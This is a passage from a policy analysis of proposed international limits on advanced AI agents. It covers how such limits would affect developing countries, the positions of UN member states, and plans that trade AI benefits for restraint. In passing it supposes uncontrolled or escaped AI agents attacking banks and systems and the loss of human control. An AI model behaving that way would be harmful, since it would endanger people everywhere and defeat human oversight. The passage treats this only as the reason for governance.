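Pakistan's objection is about fairness, and its government accepts part of the case for limits. Foreign Minister Mohammad Ishaq Dar told the Security Council that humans must keep control over limits on the speed and nature of AI's future capabilities (Geo News, *Pakistan urges human control over AI, warns against technological exclusion*, 2026). He also welcomed the recognition that competition was driving a race that no one could win safely (The Express Tribune, *Pakistan warns against AI-driven inequality*, 2026). But he warned that if a few set the pace while restrictions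 held others back, existing divides would worsen and a safety agenda could turn into a strategy of technological exclusion. Because everyone would bear the risks of uncontrolled AI, he said, the decisions could not rest with "a handful of companies or capitals".

Dar wants these matters decided in UN forums open to every state. Pakistan also has military reasons to want restraint. In 2025 its defence minister told the Council that one nuclear-armed state had used autonomous munitions against another that May, when Pakistan and India fought for four days (Dawn's *Pakistan calls for AI to be regulated under UN charter* (2025)). In November 2026 Shah asked for a ban on using AI against nuclear command and communications systems (Geo News' *At UNSC, Pakistan seeks AI guardrails to curb arms race* (2026)). If Pakistan fears falling behind India, it has something to gain from rules that bind both.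 Its distrust of powerful governments is selective, however, since it is a founding member of China's World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization.

India's foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, defended national sovereignty over AI on 26 September, asserting "the right of each nation" to shape its AI ecosystem by developing its own models and deciding how to use them (NDTV, *Every Nation Has Right To Shape Its AI Ecosystem*). Prokerala's *Jaishankar backs national control over AI at UN* (2026) interprets this as support for national choice over a single path for all. A year earlier, a senior Indian diplomat made a similar argument in the Security Council, saying that states should avoid stigmatising technologies and must not restrict access to them for developmental uses (George, 2025, *UNSC Open Debate on 'Artificial Intelligence and International Peace and Security'*).

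An exemption for scientific AI would largely meet George's request about access. It would not satisfy Jaishankar, because India could have every weather and protein model it wanted and still be unable to build the systems it chose. A universal forum of the kind Pakistan wants would not be enough either, since it could still forbid India from building some systems. India has stayed out of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty for more than half a century because the treaty allows five states weapons it denies to the rest. That record suggests that India would look first at whether a limit on agents was the same for everyone, and might refuse even an equal one.

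Argentina's president, Javier Milei, objected on free-market grounds. He told the Assembly that government control of AI innovation meant "granting some people … the power to limit what everyone else can create", according to a machine transcript quoted by Jahangir and Hendrix. Milei and Dar both fear that a few people will decide for everyone else. Dar is worried about powerful companies and capitals, but Milei is worried about governments in general, so he would also oppose the UN forum that Dar proposes. No fund, exemption or voting rule would resolve his objection. Other states would have to deter Argentina from hosting developers who were escaping the limits, or accept that it might host them.

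### Whom a limit on agents would hold back

The weakest step in the argument that limits protect those already ahead is the inference that a limit keeps everyone in their current position. Whether it does depends on what the limit measures.

Suppose that country A has a million advanced AI chips and country B has ten thousand. If a treaty banned the purchase of new chips, A would keep its hundred-to-one advantage for as long as the treaty lasted. If the treaty instead capped how capable an agent may be, A would reach the cap first, and B could keep improving its agents until they were as good as A's, though A could still run a hundred copies for every one of B's. A cap on capability therefore holds back the leaders first, and it is the limit that the case against dangerous agents most directly supports.

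If negotiators set the cap below what A's companies already run, and let those companies keep their systems, A would have agents that nobody else was allowed to build. India objects to the same kind of two-class arrangement in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and a clause protecting existing products could introduce it here almost unnoticed.

Under any cap on agents, the leaders would also keep their data centres running, and their researchers would still know how to build the systems that the treaty had stopped. A could start again within weeks of the cap lifting. B would have gained from the pause only if it had used the time to train people and build power stations, and it would have needed money to do that.

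The UN's Dialogue on AI covers only non-military AI, so limits negotiated there would also not apply to military agents, and the states with the most advanced AI would presumably keep developing them. For Pakistan, this gap might matter more than anything in the civilian rules.

Limits on AI agents could hurt poorer countries most by restricting open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Users can turn such a model into an agent, and nobody can recall it once it is released, so regulators who wanted to cap agents would have good reason to block the release of the strongest open-weight models too. Rich countries could keep renting capable closed models from supervised companies, while a university in Dhaka that depends on free models it can modify would stop getting better ones. Much of the burden of a rule aimed at the leading developers would then fall on people who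 have never built a frontier model.

The claim about lasting dependence also needs to be compared with what would happen without limits. Malaysia's foreign minister, Mohamad Haji Hasan, complained in September that the "Global South" could not become merely a place for data centres while others made the decisions about AI, according to Prokerala's *India backs sovereign AI models at UN* (2026). Belize's prime minister, John Briceño, warned that poorly governed AI could leave developing countries dependent on technologies and rules designed elsewhere, The Straits Times reported. Both dangers have arisen with no limit on agents in force. If capable agents speed up the research that produces their successors, the countries that own them will pull further ahead each year, and a cap would be one of the few ways to slow this. If cheap open models are letting other countries catch up, a cap that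 stopped those models would hurt those countries. Catching up is more plausible in using AI than in building it, given who owns the data centres.

Some evidence also counts against the idea that the leaders want limits to protect themselves. The American government claims the lead in AI but rejects limits, and President Trump has called warnings about AI a "hoax". Mark Zuckerberg of Meta has kept his distance from the calls to slow down. Altman and Amodei support limits, but their motives remain uncertain because a leading company might well like a rule that kept out new rivals. Altman did tell the Security Council that the most important decisions "cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026).

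Some groups that distrust the leaders still support limits. The civil-society coalitions that cited the 90% figure call the present course of AI neocolonial, but they also want AI developers to follow the precautionary principle. They proposed a global moratorium on selling and using systems that pose a high risk to human rights, such as remote biometric recognition and AI-driven autonomous weapons. The proposal is aimed at surveillance and weapons more than at agents in general, but it comes from campaigners in developing countries.

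### Terms that could answer the suspicion

Negotiators could set a cap that required the largest developers to use less computing power each year to train agents, while letting smaller ones expand until they reached the same level. This resembles the climate principle of common but differentiated responsibilities, under which all states share a duty and those with more capacity do more. The coalitions asked for that principle to apply to AI cooperation, and Guterres told the Security Council in November that "the countries with the greatest AI capabilities carry the greatest responsibility".

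The comparison with climate is limited because a poor country's extra emissions add only a little to a global total, whereas one uncontrolled agent could do serious harm from anywhere. The ceiling on capability would therefore have to be the same everywhere, but countries could differ in how soon they make cuts, whether they pay for inspection and how early they open their laboratories. The countries already ahead would also have to withdraw any existing agents above the ceiling, or the equal ceiling that India might insist on would bind only newcomers. These terms would do most to address Pakistan's complaint about fairness. They would also partly address Nigeria's complaint about growth, because countries far below the ceiling could keep building.

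A sunset clause, which ends the limits on a fixed date unless states renew them, would address the fear that a pause becomes permanent. But when the limits lapsed, the countries with the most chips and the most experienced researchers would gain most from the restart, and any leading country whose consent was needed for renewal could end the limits by refusing. Countries that are behind might do better with limits that last until states agree that specified safety tests have been passed, and a review every few years of whether the leading countries are actually stopping.

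So it matters who votes. If each UN member had one vote, the G77's 134 states could together supply the 129 votes needed for a two-thirds majority of 193. They did not vote together on China's peaceful-uses resolution in 2021 or on Russia's draft about AI in November 2026. The United States and China would be very unlikely to let a G77 majority decide when their companies could resume work. A double majority is more plausible, with the limits lifted only if most states and most of the states with advanced AI agreed. Developing countries could then block a restart they thought unsafe or unfair, but they could not force one. Pakistan would gain the voice it asks for. India would gain less, since it cares more about being free to build AI than about helping decide when others may. Even this weaker vote would require the United States to drop its objection to international control of AI.

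Exceptions and restricted models need a different remedy, because most states will never vote on them. The published rules could list the security conditions that a hospital, university or national cyber team must meet to use a restricted system, apply them equally to applicants from every country, and let refused applicants appeal to a panel that includes experts from developing countries. Under the diffusion rule, a company from the middle group that met the security standards still faced a cap on the chips it could put in each country. A Kenyan cyber team that met the published conditions would need to know that it could not then be restricted because of its nationality.

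## The case that limits and benefits are each owed without a trade

Equal ceilings, published conditions and a right of appeal would make limits on agents fairer, but developing countries would still be accepting the limits in exchange for benefits. That exchange may be unnecessary. If limits already protect developing countries, paying them to agree wastes money. If rich countries already owe them a share in AI, attaching conditions to that share is closer to extortion than to generosity. Nobody appears to have criticized this exchange specifically, so both objections are drawn from positions that people took for other reasons.

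### Protection as a reason to want limits

An AI agent can attack banks in Bridgetown as easily as in Boston, and a disease engineered with an AI system's help would cross borders as COVID-19 did. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, made a similar argument for international oversight in September 2026, writing that effective safeguards need cooperation "because these risks cross borders", according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*.

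Most developing countries would also bear the risk without much of the profit. The American government can weigh the danger of an uncontrolled agent against tax revenue, jobs and its lead over China. Barbados faces the same danger but benefits mostly from the products its people can buy. It therefore has reason to want stricter limits than the United States does, even if it cares no more about safety.

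Low-income countries' weak defences add to the case. These countries have very few teams that could respond to a cyberattack. The nearest precedent for engineered disease is COVID-19. At the end of 2021, a year after vaccination began, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose, while most people in rich countries had.

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, a petition from September 2025, calls on governments to agree on prohibitions by the end of 2026. It names engineered pandemics and the loss of human control among the dangers, but leaves governments to choose the red lines. Gizmodo's *AI Experts Urgently Call on Governments to Think About Maybe Doing Something* lists Juan Manuel Santos, a former president of Colombia, among the first 200 or so signatories, though he no longer speaks for a government.

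The claim that weakly defended states would suffer first has less support. The best-known incidents of 2026 hit an American company and an Australian government website, as one would expect if stray agents go where the valuable systems are. Poor countries have fewer such systems online, but they are also less able to notice a break-in, so the known cases may leave out some of theirs.

Because poor countries are short of doctors, delaying AI would hurt them, but they also have the most to fear from an engineered disease. The scientific-AI exemption would ease that conflict whether or not anyone paid them, so someone who accepts the argument from self-interest could support the exemption without the payment.

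### Five signatures out of 134

The appeal that Finland and Norway launched on 21 September 2026 is the most direct evidence that some governments see their interests this way. Twenty-two leaders, from 20 countries and the European Commission, signed it at launch. In the full text, published in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), they ask companies to accept mandatory tests before deployment, with independent evaluators who have enough access to judge the risks. They ask governments to adopt common standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also want UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crosses certain capability thresholds. Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, compared the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency,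 according to News' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026).

Five of the 20 countries belong to the G77: Bahrain, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates. The presidents of Kazakhstan and Moldova and the foreign minister of Türkiye also signed, but their countries are outside the group. Bahrain, Singapore and the Emirates are rich, so Kenya and South Africa are the only G77 countries on the original list that need much of the help the group asks for. None of the least developed countries was on that list.

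Nine more countries signed soon afterwards (The Independent Singapore, *AI incident reporting is one way for countries to strengthen safety cooperation*). Leaders from 31 countries met online on 28 October (the Romanian outlet Calea Europeană, *Inteligența Artificială a devenit o prioritate de politică externă și de securitate*, 2026). Wong used the meeting to promote a pilot scheme for reporting AI incidents, including near misses, as airlines do. Ten AI companies made a firmer pledge in Paris on 9 November, agreeing to some independent testing and to shut down systems that go wrong. Bahrain was the only G77 member among the six governments that backed it (BetaKit, *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*).

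Signing the September appeal is weak evidence of support for limits on agents, since a president could sign it and still oppose a cap. The text sets no thresholds and creates no testing regime (Hindustan Times, *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*, 2026), and it does not explicitly ask for a slowdown. Støre went further in a Finnish-language press release, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026), saying that the most advanced models must be developed at a speed that lets people keep control of them.

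The appeal shows two presidents of middle-income African countries supporting control of frontier AI with no promise of payment in the text. The signatories also wanted help for poorer countries. They called for stronger oversight "without widening the gap between countries in access to the benefits of AI", and for every region to have scientific capacity and trusted evaluation. They listed these aims together, without making any of them conditional on another.

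Türkiye and Barbados also asked for rules. President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan told the General Assembly on 22 September that a common legal framework for AI was "long overdue", and urged states to move faster towards a UN convention. Two days later Mia Mottley said that AI would affect every state, so every state must have a chance to shape the rules. As quoted by Jahangir and Hendrix, neither leader says what the rules should forbid. A convention could ban dangerous agents or deal only with privacy and technology transfer. Mottley's other proposals, an emergency switch and payment for damage, would give Barbados some control over the AI it buys and some redress for accidents, but would not stop a Californian company from building a more capable agent.

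Developing countries also have a reason to care because the danger might begin on their own territory. Abungu, Malonza and Adan (2023), in *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome?*, argue that India, Singapore, Brazil and others could help determine whether AI causes a global catastrophe. Some of these countries could host the data centres that train a dangerous system, or have developers able to modify a powerful open-weight model into a riskier one. The paper is mainly about influence, and a country with influence over AI may not want to use it to secure limits. But a government that might host such a system has a stronger reason to want rules than one that expects only to buy AI from abroad.

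### What surveys can and cannot settle

Opinion polls provide little evidence on whether people in developing countries would support slowing AI. One of the broader polls, the Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025), asked adults in 25 countries in early 2025 whether the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. Seven of the countries belong to the G77: Argentina, Brazil, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa. Most national samples had about a thousand people.

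Across the 25 countries Pew surveyed, a median of 34% of people felt more concerned than excited about AI, 16% felt more excited, and 42% felt both equally. About half of people in both Brazil and the United States were mainly concerned, so worry about AI is not confined to rich countries. However, many people had thought little about the subject. Only 14% of Indians and 12% of Kenyans had heard or read a lot about AI, compared with roughly half of Americans. In India, 89% trusted their own country to regulate AI well, which suggests they might prefer Indian rules to a treaty.

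The wording makes this poor evidence about limits. Someone who worries about AI in daily life may be thinking of scams or lost jobs, and may have no view on whether OpenAI should build a more capable agent. The seven countries are a small part of a bloc of 134, and none is among the least developed. The interviews also took place more than a year before the break-ins of July 2026. A better survey would ask people whether their government should support a worldwide limit on the most capable agents if AI for clinics and farms stayed available. A second version would add that the limit might delay some cures. The difference between the answers would show how much support depends on the exemption.

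### Why the G77 has not asked for limits

The Group of 77's joint statements do not ask for limits on AI agents, which is odd if limits would protect developing countries. The statements came before the attack on Hugging Face, but that explains only part of the omission, because the risks were already publicly debated and the group had addressed sanctions and minerals.

A lack of attention probably matters more. In *The World Doesn't Need Another UN AI Declaration. It Needs Architecture*, Bąk, Sarin and Mak (2026) write that Asian policymakers are busy keeping pace with foreign technology, and that the region has "barely moved the needle" on catastrophic risk. A ministry whose staff cannot evaluate a frontier model will struggle to propose limits on one. Bąk and his co-authors don't take this inattention as evidence that the region is safe, and they want the Dialogue to set up a permanent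 group with balanced regional membership to commission technical assessments and help define which capabilities need restraint.

Another obstacle is that the group generally speaks by consensus, so Argentina's opposition to regulating in advance could keep a request for limits out of a joint text even if most members wanted one. Members may also be holding back because asking for limits now would give up a concession they might later trade for something. There is no direct evidence of this, but a government with that motive would be unlikely to announce it.

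Another possibility is that many members simply think limits would require them to give up too much. Abungu and his co-authors point to the climate negotiations, where the claim that a low-carbon transition would hinder growth shaped what developing countries demanded. They ask what would happen if the same countries came to see highly capable AI as crucial to their development. Nigeria came close to taking that position in its September speech.

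The argument from self-interest works better as advice to governments than as a prediction of how they will vote. Kenya and South Africa show that a developing country can support controls without getting anything in return. But most of the group's members had not signed even the mild Finnish–Norwegian appeal by late November. Some may never have considered it, but an advocate of limits could not count on their support.

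### Benefits as something owed

Civil-society groups argue from justice more sharply than governments do. The Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance, two coalitions that have called the present course of AI neocolonial, argued in July 2026 that a few companies design and control AI in ways that capture value from developing countries and disadvantage them in trade, taxation and intellectual property. As CADE summarises their statement, they want global commitments to fund AI infrastructure and models led by people in developing countries. They also propose a "CERN for AI", named after the European physics laboratory. It would be a public computing facility with a central hub and a network of research centres, open to researchers from developing countries.

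On this view, rich countries would return value that developing countries helped to create. Developing countries supply minerals and data, and some of their workers rate the answers that companies use to train models. The claim also rests on risk, because if a company in one country endangers people everywhere else, those people can claim compensation whether or not they helped to build the system.

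The coalitions' premises imply an objection to conditional benefits, although CADE's summary doesn't include one. In a 1969 essay on coercion, the philosopher Robert Nozick distinguished threats from offers by asking what would happen, or ought to happen, without the proposal. An employer who promises workers a bonus for signing a new contract is making an offer, but one who withholds last month's wages until they sign is making a threat, because the workers are already owed those wages. If AI benefits are owed in the same way, giving them only to states that accept a cap on agents is a threat.

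So the dispute is about what rich countries already owe. The International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights recognises everyone's right to enjoy the benefits of scientific progress, but the United States signed it in 1977 and has never ratified it. The World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property does bind the United States. It requires developed countries to give their companies incentives to transfer technology to the least developed countries, but that group excludes Kenya and India, and modest incentives are enough to comply. The Global Digital Compact's promises on AI capacity are voluntary. None of these texts creates a legal right to chips or frontier models, so the case for providing those has to be moral.

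The UN's 1992 climate convention reverses the condition, recognising that how far developing countries carry out their commitments will depend on whether developed countries provide the finance and technology they promised. If AI cooperation followed the climate model that the coalitions favour, rich countries would provide support first, and poorer countries' duties would grow as it arrived.

The objection is stronger against withdrawing tools already in use than against withholding new benefits. Suppose a state refused to accept limits on agents, and other governments then cut its hospitals off from a diagnostic model they were already using. Patients would lose something they had because of a decision they did not make. Sick children in Argentina, for example, are not responsible for President Milei's views on regulation. Refusing the same government a place in a new, shared computing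 centre is much easier to defend, unless the centre itself is something rich countries owe. Negotiators could meet much of the objection by keeping health and farming tools open to everyone and attaching conditions only to the newer and more expensive benefits.

### What would move rich countries to pay

Under the justice argument, it is hard to see who would provide the money if rich countries got nothing in return. Moral appeals for their money have a poor record. In 1970 the General Assembly set a target for developed countries to give 0.7% of national income in aid, and in 2024 only Denmark, Luxembourg, Norway and Sweden met it. Norway helped to launch the September appeal and Denmark signed it, so some of the governments that want controls on frontier AI also give generously. But the companies with the most capable models are not based in any of these four countries.

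Some appeals to justice have changed international rules. Abungu and his co-authors cite the claim that public health matters more than intellectual property. At Doha in 2001, members of the World Trade Organization affirmed that governments could override drug patents to protect health, and cheap generic medicines helped bring HIV treatment to millions of people. That success mostly required patent holders to give up some control, which suggests that developing countries may find it easier to win free licences for scientific models than money for chips.

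Governments also give money for reasons of their own. Since 2003 the United States has spent more than $100 billion on its global HIV programme without asking the countries it helped to sign a treaty. South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, has proposed a Global AI Hub so that no country is "excluded from the fundamental benefits of AI". Jahangir and Hendrix report the proposal but mention no budget for it and no link to limits on AI agents.

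Self-interest is a firmer basis for some kinds of help. Bąk and his co-authors argue that when a regulator in Southeast Asia cannot assess a frontier model, everyone has a problem of "detection, response and remedy". Rich countries therefore have a reason to pay for incident teams and testing laboratories abroad, as they do for disease surveillance. Self-interest gives them little reason to pay for a model that predicts harvests.

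The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Rome Declaration for an Unarmed and Disarming Peace* (2026) names benefit-sharing alongside restraint as a way to reduce the risks of an AI arms race. A country that expects a share of the gains has less reason to race for them. This argument might persuade rich countries to share with India, but it gives them little reason to share with Zambia, which is in no position to race.

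A shared AI facility modeled on CERN would also benefit its funders. CERN's member states contribute roughly according to national income, and scientists from all of them use its machines. Rich countries could meet their duty by paying most of the bill for an AI version, while gaining research capacity for their own universities. This may be the most realistic way to raise large sums without making anyone accept limits on agents.

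The sums needed to begin are small compared with past aid. In most years, the American HIV programme has spent more than the $3 billion that Guterres wants for AI capacity building.

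## The case for trading benefits for restraint

A government that feels no duty to share AI with poorer countries may still share it in exchange for something it wants from them. Since 2023, researchers have published several plans for giving AI benefits to states that accept safety rules. Some mostly reward states for joining, while others mostly punish them for staying out. This difference affects whether a poor country gains from the deal or accepts it only because it can't refuse.

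### What rich countries could offer

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) describes three kinds of benefit-sharing. Governments and companies could share the resources used to make AI, such as compute, data, skilled people and knowledge of training methods. They could share access to finished systems through apps, paid APIs or open-weight models. Or they could share money, for instance through a fund financed by AI companies' profits or by taxes.

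Shared resources come closest to the G77's wish to shape AI as well as use it, but each resource is of little use without the others. A university that receives chips also needs engineers and reliable electricity to use them. Giving access to an existing AI system costs less, but users may still struggle to afford it. In January 2025, a year of ChatGPT's $20 monthly subscription cost at least a fifth of average annual income in low-income countries. Money is the most flexible benefit, since a government can spend it on AI or on something it needs more, but it may also be the hardest to obtain. OpenAI originally capped its investors' returns and promised any excess to its non-profit parent, but dropped the cap in 2025.

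Providers keep more control over some of these benefits than others. A company can cut off a country's access to its models overnight, and a cloud provider can do the same with compute, but nobody can take back an engineer's training or a model that people have already downloaded.

Dennis and her co-authors also distinguish three motives for sharing. Some people want to speed up growth in poorer countries. Others want technological self-determination, a country's ability to develop, adopt and regulate technology without undue outside control. Leading states may also share for geopolitical reasons, such as winning allies or getting other governments to cooperate on safety.

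Only the geopolitical motive gives donors a reason to attach conditions. A donor whose only aim is to reduce child deaths from malaria would send a prediction tool to any country that could use it, whatever its policy on agents. A government that wants limits on agents needs other countries to adopt them too. All states may be safer under common rules, but each can gain by ignoring them, for example by attracting developers who want to avoid inspection. Dennis and her co-authors suggest that leading states could change this incentive by giving benefits only to states that take part in agreements to reduce the risks.

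They also warn that some shared benefits could make the danger worse. A state far behind in AI may see no point in racing, but may decide it has a chance of winning if it receives advanced technology. Extra chips could have that effect, while a better weather model almost certainly would not, which is one reason to prefer sharing scientific AI.

### Rewards for members and penalties for outsiders

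*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposes an agreement built around the United States and its democratic allies, which together account for more than 90% of the chip supply chain's value. Members would regulate frontier AI at home to prevent catastrophes. Those likely to gain most from AI would fund benefits for the others, and all members would keep advanced chips and large data centres out of the hands of non-members. Most states willing to accept these duties could join.

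O'Keefe wants the benefits to compensate members for the burden of the rules. Recipients could choose among subsidised models, help adapting them to local needs, computing power to run them, training and cash. A member that broke the rules would risk being expelled and losing frontier hardware and software. The agreement would not cover models without dangerous capabilities, so most scientific AI would not need a special exemption, though a tool that helped to design viruses might need one.

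*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes giving a single international laboratory the sole right to develop advanced AI. Signatories would ban everyone else from training a model with more than about 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. That limit is below outside estimates for GPT-4, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. Development of narrow systems, such as those that read medical scans or detect fraud, could continue freely. The laboratory would begin with narrow systems for scientific problems, building on AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's model for predicting the shapes of proteins. It would share the results among the signatories after checking that they were safe.

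MAGIC comes closer than the other plans to the exchange described at the start, because it combines a limit on the most capable AI, freedom for narrow AI and a guaranteed share of scientific results. But its limit applies to the size of a training run, so it could miss smaller agents. The benefits would come from a laboratory that does not exist, and Hausenloy and his co-authors do not address whether governments could be persuaded to accept the plan. For security reasons, they accept that many states might join the ban without taking part in the most advanced research. A developing country that wanted to help build AI might therefore receive the laboratory's discoveries but have little part in making them.

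*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes enforcing agreed standards for regulating civilian AI mainly through trade. An International AI Organization would certify countries that met the standards. Certified countries would refuse imports containing AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to sell those countries specialised chips. If Kenya lost its certificate, a Nairobi company that built software on a Kenyan frontier model could not sell that software in Germany.

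Sanctions often fail because each government hopes that others will bear the cost. Under this plan, a country could keep its certificate only by enforcing the restrictions, so a German government that kept buying from uncertified countries would put German exports at risk. The organisation could make joining cheap for developing countries by offering to inspect companies on their behalf. The organisation or a separate body would also share safe AI technology, but the main incentive to join would be the fear of losing markets.

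Trager, Kreps and Harack suggest in *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI* that a few major states could start the scheme and use their trade policies to draw in the rest. That would be quicker than waiting for every country to agree, but it would revive the complaint that the leading states write the rules, unless the founders included developing countries from the start, as the full plan recommends.

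*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) raises the possibility that future rules will restrict access to powerful AI in countries that govern it badly. If so, an international body that trained a country's regulators would help it qualify for access. The same training would make it easier for the country to apply limits on AI and to obtain its benefits.

*AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, Oxford's AI governance centre, December 2025) defines benefit-sharing as fair access to AI's opportunities and gains "under conditions of safety". It proposes that rich countries redistribute some of the economic gains, transfer technology and help poorer countries use it. It combines this with non-proliferation, or stopping dangerous capabilities from spreading. Non-proliferation usually restricts countries that lack a technology more than those that have it, whereas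 a cap on agents would also bind the countries leading in AI.

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, July 2026) focuses more on how limits would end. It assumes that the NATO states and China have agreed to cap the compute for training any one model. No NATO state belongs to the G77 group of developing countries. Finke expects the signatories to press other countries to sign, and the scenario includes no payment to those countries.

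Finke wants the cap to last for a fixed period. The signatories would set up a new organisation at the start, which would then specify when they could safely raise the cap. The length of the period and the membership of the organisation both matter greatly to countries with growth to lose. If the organisation contained only experts chosen by NATO governments and China, a country that had signed under pressure would have no say in when the pressure ended. Finke would let members leave on four months' notice in extraordinary circumstances, such as an outsider acquiring enough chips to train a model at the cap.

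The plans ask for quite different things under the name of restraint:

| Plan | What members receive | Condition for receiving it | What members do in return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dennis and colleagues, one of several options | Resources, access to AI systems or money | Taking part in agreements to reduce AI risks | Follow common safety rules |
| O'Keefe | A choice of models, computing power, training or cash, mainly for developing countries | Membership and compliance | Regulate frontier AI and keep chips from non-members |
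| Hausenloy and colleagues | Scientific results and later economic gains from the joint laboratory | Signing the treaty | Ban large training runs everywhere else |
| Trager and colleagues | Free trade in AI goods, with help and safe technology for developing countries | Certification of national rules | Regulate AI and restrict trade with uncertified countries |
| Adan and colleagues | Economic gains, technology and capacity building | Conditions of safety | Stop dangerous capabilities from spreading |
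| Finke | A path towards raising the cap, with no payment in the scenario | Signing the agreement | Obey a cap on training compute |

### When joining pays

A government deciding whether to accept limits on agents would compare what it gets by joining with what it gets by staying out. A simplified version of that comparison is:

S + pB − C ≥ O

The state joins if the left side is at least as large as the right. The letters stand for:

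- S, the extra safety the state gains by its own joining
- B, the value of the promised benefits
- p, the chance that they arrive
- C, the growth the state forgoes by obeying the limits
- O, the outside option, which is what it can get by staying out

S covers only the safety that depends on the state's own decision. If the limits prevent an uncontrolled agent in California from attacking banks around the world, Zambia's banks are safer whether or not Zambia signed. If G is the safety that members and outsiders both enjoy, Zambia gets G + S + pB − C by joining and G + O by staying out. G is in both totals, so its size doesn't affect which is larger. Zambia's government could therefore think the agreement excellent and still do better by staying out while others join.

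Some safety would depend on joining, since members might receive early warnings about escaped agents or help with testing the systems they buy. A state's signature can also make the whole agreement stronger. Zambia's would add very little because the country has little capacity to build dangerous agents. The United Arab Emirates could make a large difference, as its companies were already pursuing frontier AI when Dennis and her co-authors wrote. If the Emirates stayed out and bought enough chips, other states might leave the agreement, as in Finke's example, and the Emirates would lose its protection too.

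The condition also explains why Kenya and South Africa could sign the Finnish–Norwegian appeal for control of frontier AI without compensation. They had to give up almost no growth, so even a small gain was enough to make signing worthwhile.

Suppose S = 1, B = 6, p = 0.5, C = 3 and O = 2, in whatever unit a government uses to compare safety with growth. The benefits are worth 6 if they arrive, but the government gives them only an even chance, so it counts them as 3. The left side, S + pB − C, is then 1 + 3 − 3 = 1, which is less than 2, so the government stays out.

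Now suppose that the givers put the money in a fund before anyone signs, and the chance of delivery, p, rises to 0.8. The expected benefits are now worth 4.8, and the left side is 1 + 4.8 − 3 = 2.8, so the state joins even though the givers have not promised anything more. If p were still 0.5, they would have to promise benefits worth 9.6 instead of 6 to reach the same expected value. With the promise at 6, the state joins once p reaches two thirds.

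The example assumes that a broken promise is worth nothing, but it could do harm. If a health ministry dismissed its analysts because it expected free access to a foreign model, and the supplier then withdrew the model, the ministry would be worse off than if the promise had never been made. Dennis and her co-authors raise this danger for any country that relies on shared AI. If the harm were worth 1 and the chance of a broken promise were 0.2, the government would subtract another 0.2, leaving 2.6. It would still join, but a promise that was less reliable or did more harm when broken could change the decision.

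C depends heavily on where the limit falls. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, found that proposed international agreements would start to regulate models at thresholds from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ training operations, a ten-thousandfold range. OpenAI used roughly 3 × 10²³ operations to train GPT-3 in 2020. The lowest threshold would cover models of that size, which a well-funded national laboratory in India might now want to build, while the highest would exempt them. Even without a ban, inspections and delays cost money.

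Scholefield and her co-authors propose that a network of government AI safety institutes should oversee the audits and have the power to pause development. Of the countries they list as having such institutes, only Singapore belongs to the G77. For the other G77 countries, C would include the risk that foreign officials could order a pause.

### What a scientific-AI exemption changes

An exemption would reduce C for every member, because each could keep using and developing the permitted AI, but the size of the reduction would vary by country. India could keep building models for drug discovery, which might preserve considerable growth. A country without the staff or electricity to run such models could hardly use the exemption.

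Guaranteed access does something different, because the value of the promised help adds to B. An exemption without guaranteed access lowers C and leaves B unchanged. With the same illustrative numbers, suppose that the exemption saves growth worth 1 and guaranteed access is worth 2 if it arrives:

| Terms | Calculation | Result when O = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Original offer | 1 + 0.5 × 6 − 3 = 1 | Stays out |
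| Exemption only | 1 + 0.5 × 6 − 2 = 2 | Only just joins |
| Exemption and guaranteed access | 1 + 0.5 × 8 − 2 = 3 | Joins |

Guaranteed access would be worth twice as much as the exemption if it arrived, but the government gives it only an even chance of arriving, so the two improve the offer equally. A state that can already build or buy scientific AI gains from the exemption as soon as it takes effect, without having to trust a donor to deliver anything. An exemption is therefore most valuable to middle-income countries with their own researchers, while the poorest countries depend on guaranteed access.

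Guaranteed access also helps persuade a state to join only if non-members don't get the same thing. Free models already on the internet are available to everyone, so, like shared safety, they give a state no reason to join. Hausenloy and his co-authors count it as an advantage that the laboratory could share its scientific results with one more country at almost no cost. But for the same reason, it would be hard to keep those results from a country that had not joined, and hard to justify trying.

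Scientific AI is a weak bargaining tool in this exchange because it is cheap and fairly safe to give away. Dennis and her co-authors recommend that leading states begin funding narrow applications for health and farming immediately, partly to build trust. If governments follow that advice, they will raise p for any later agreement but give away part of B. They would then have to rely mostly on offers of computing centres, specialist staff and long-term funding, which cost much more than copies of a protein model.

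This weakness is another reason to leave health and farming tools open to everyone and attach conditions only to more expensive help. Any country could download a crop-disease model, for example, while members would also receive a team to retrain it on local crops, computing time and a guarantee of ten years of support. Many poor countries would value this extra help more than the model.

### Offers and threats

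The condition for joining has a serious limitation because it can be met even when the agreement would leave the state worse off than before.

In the original example, joining is worth 1 to the state and staying out is worth 2. The members could raise the value of joining by giving more, or they could ban chip sales to outsiders, which might reduce the value of staying out to 1. After a ban, the state would join because it had no better choice, and it would be left with 1 instead of 2. Diplomats could still present the agreement as a success.

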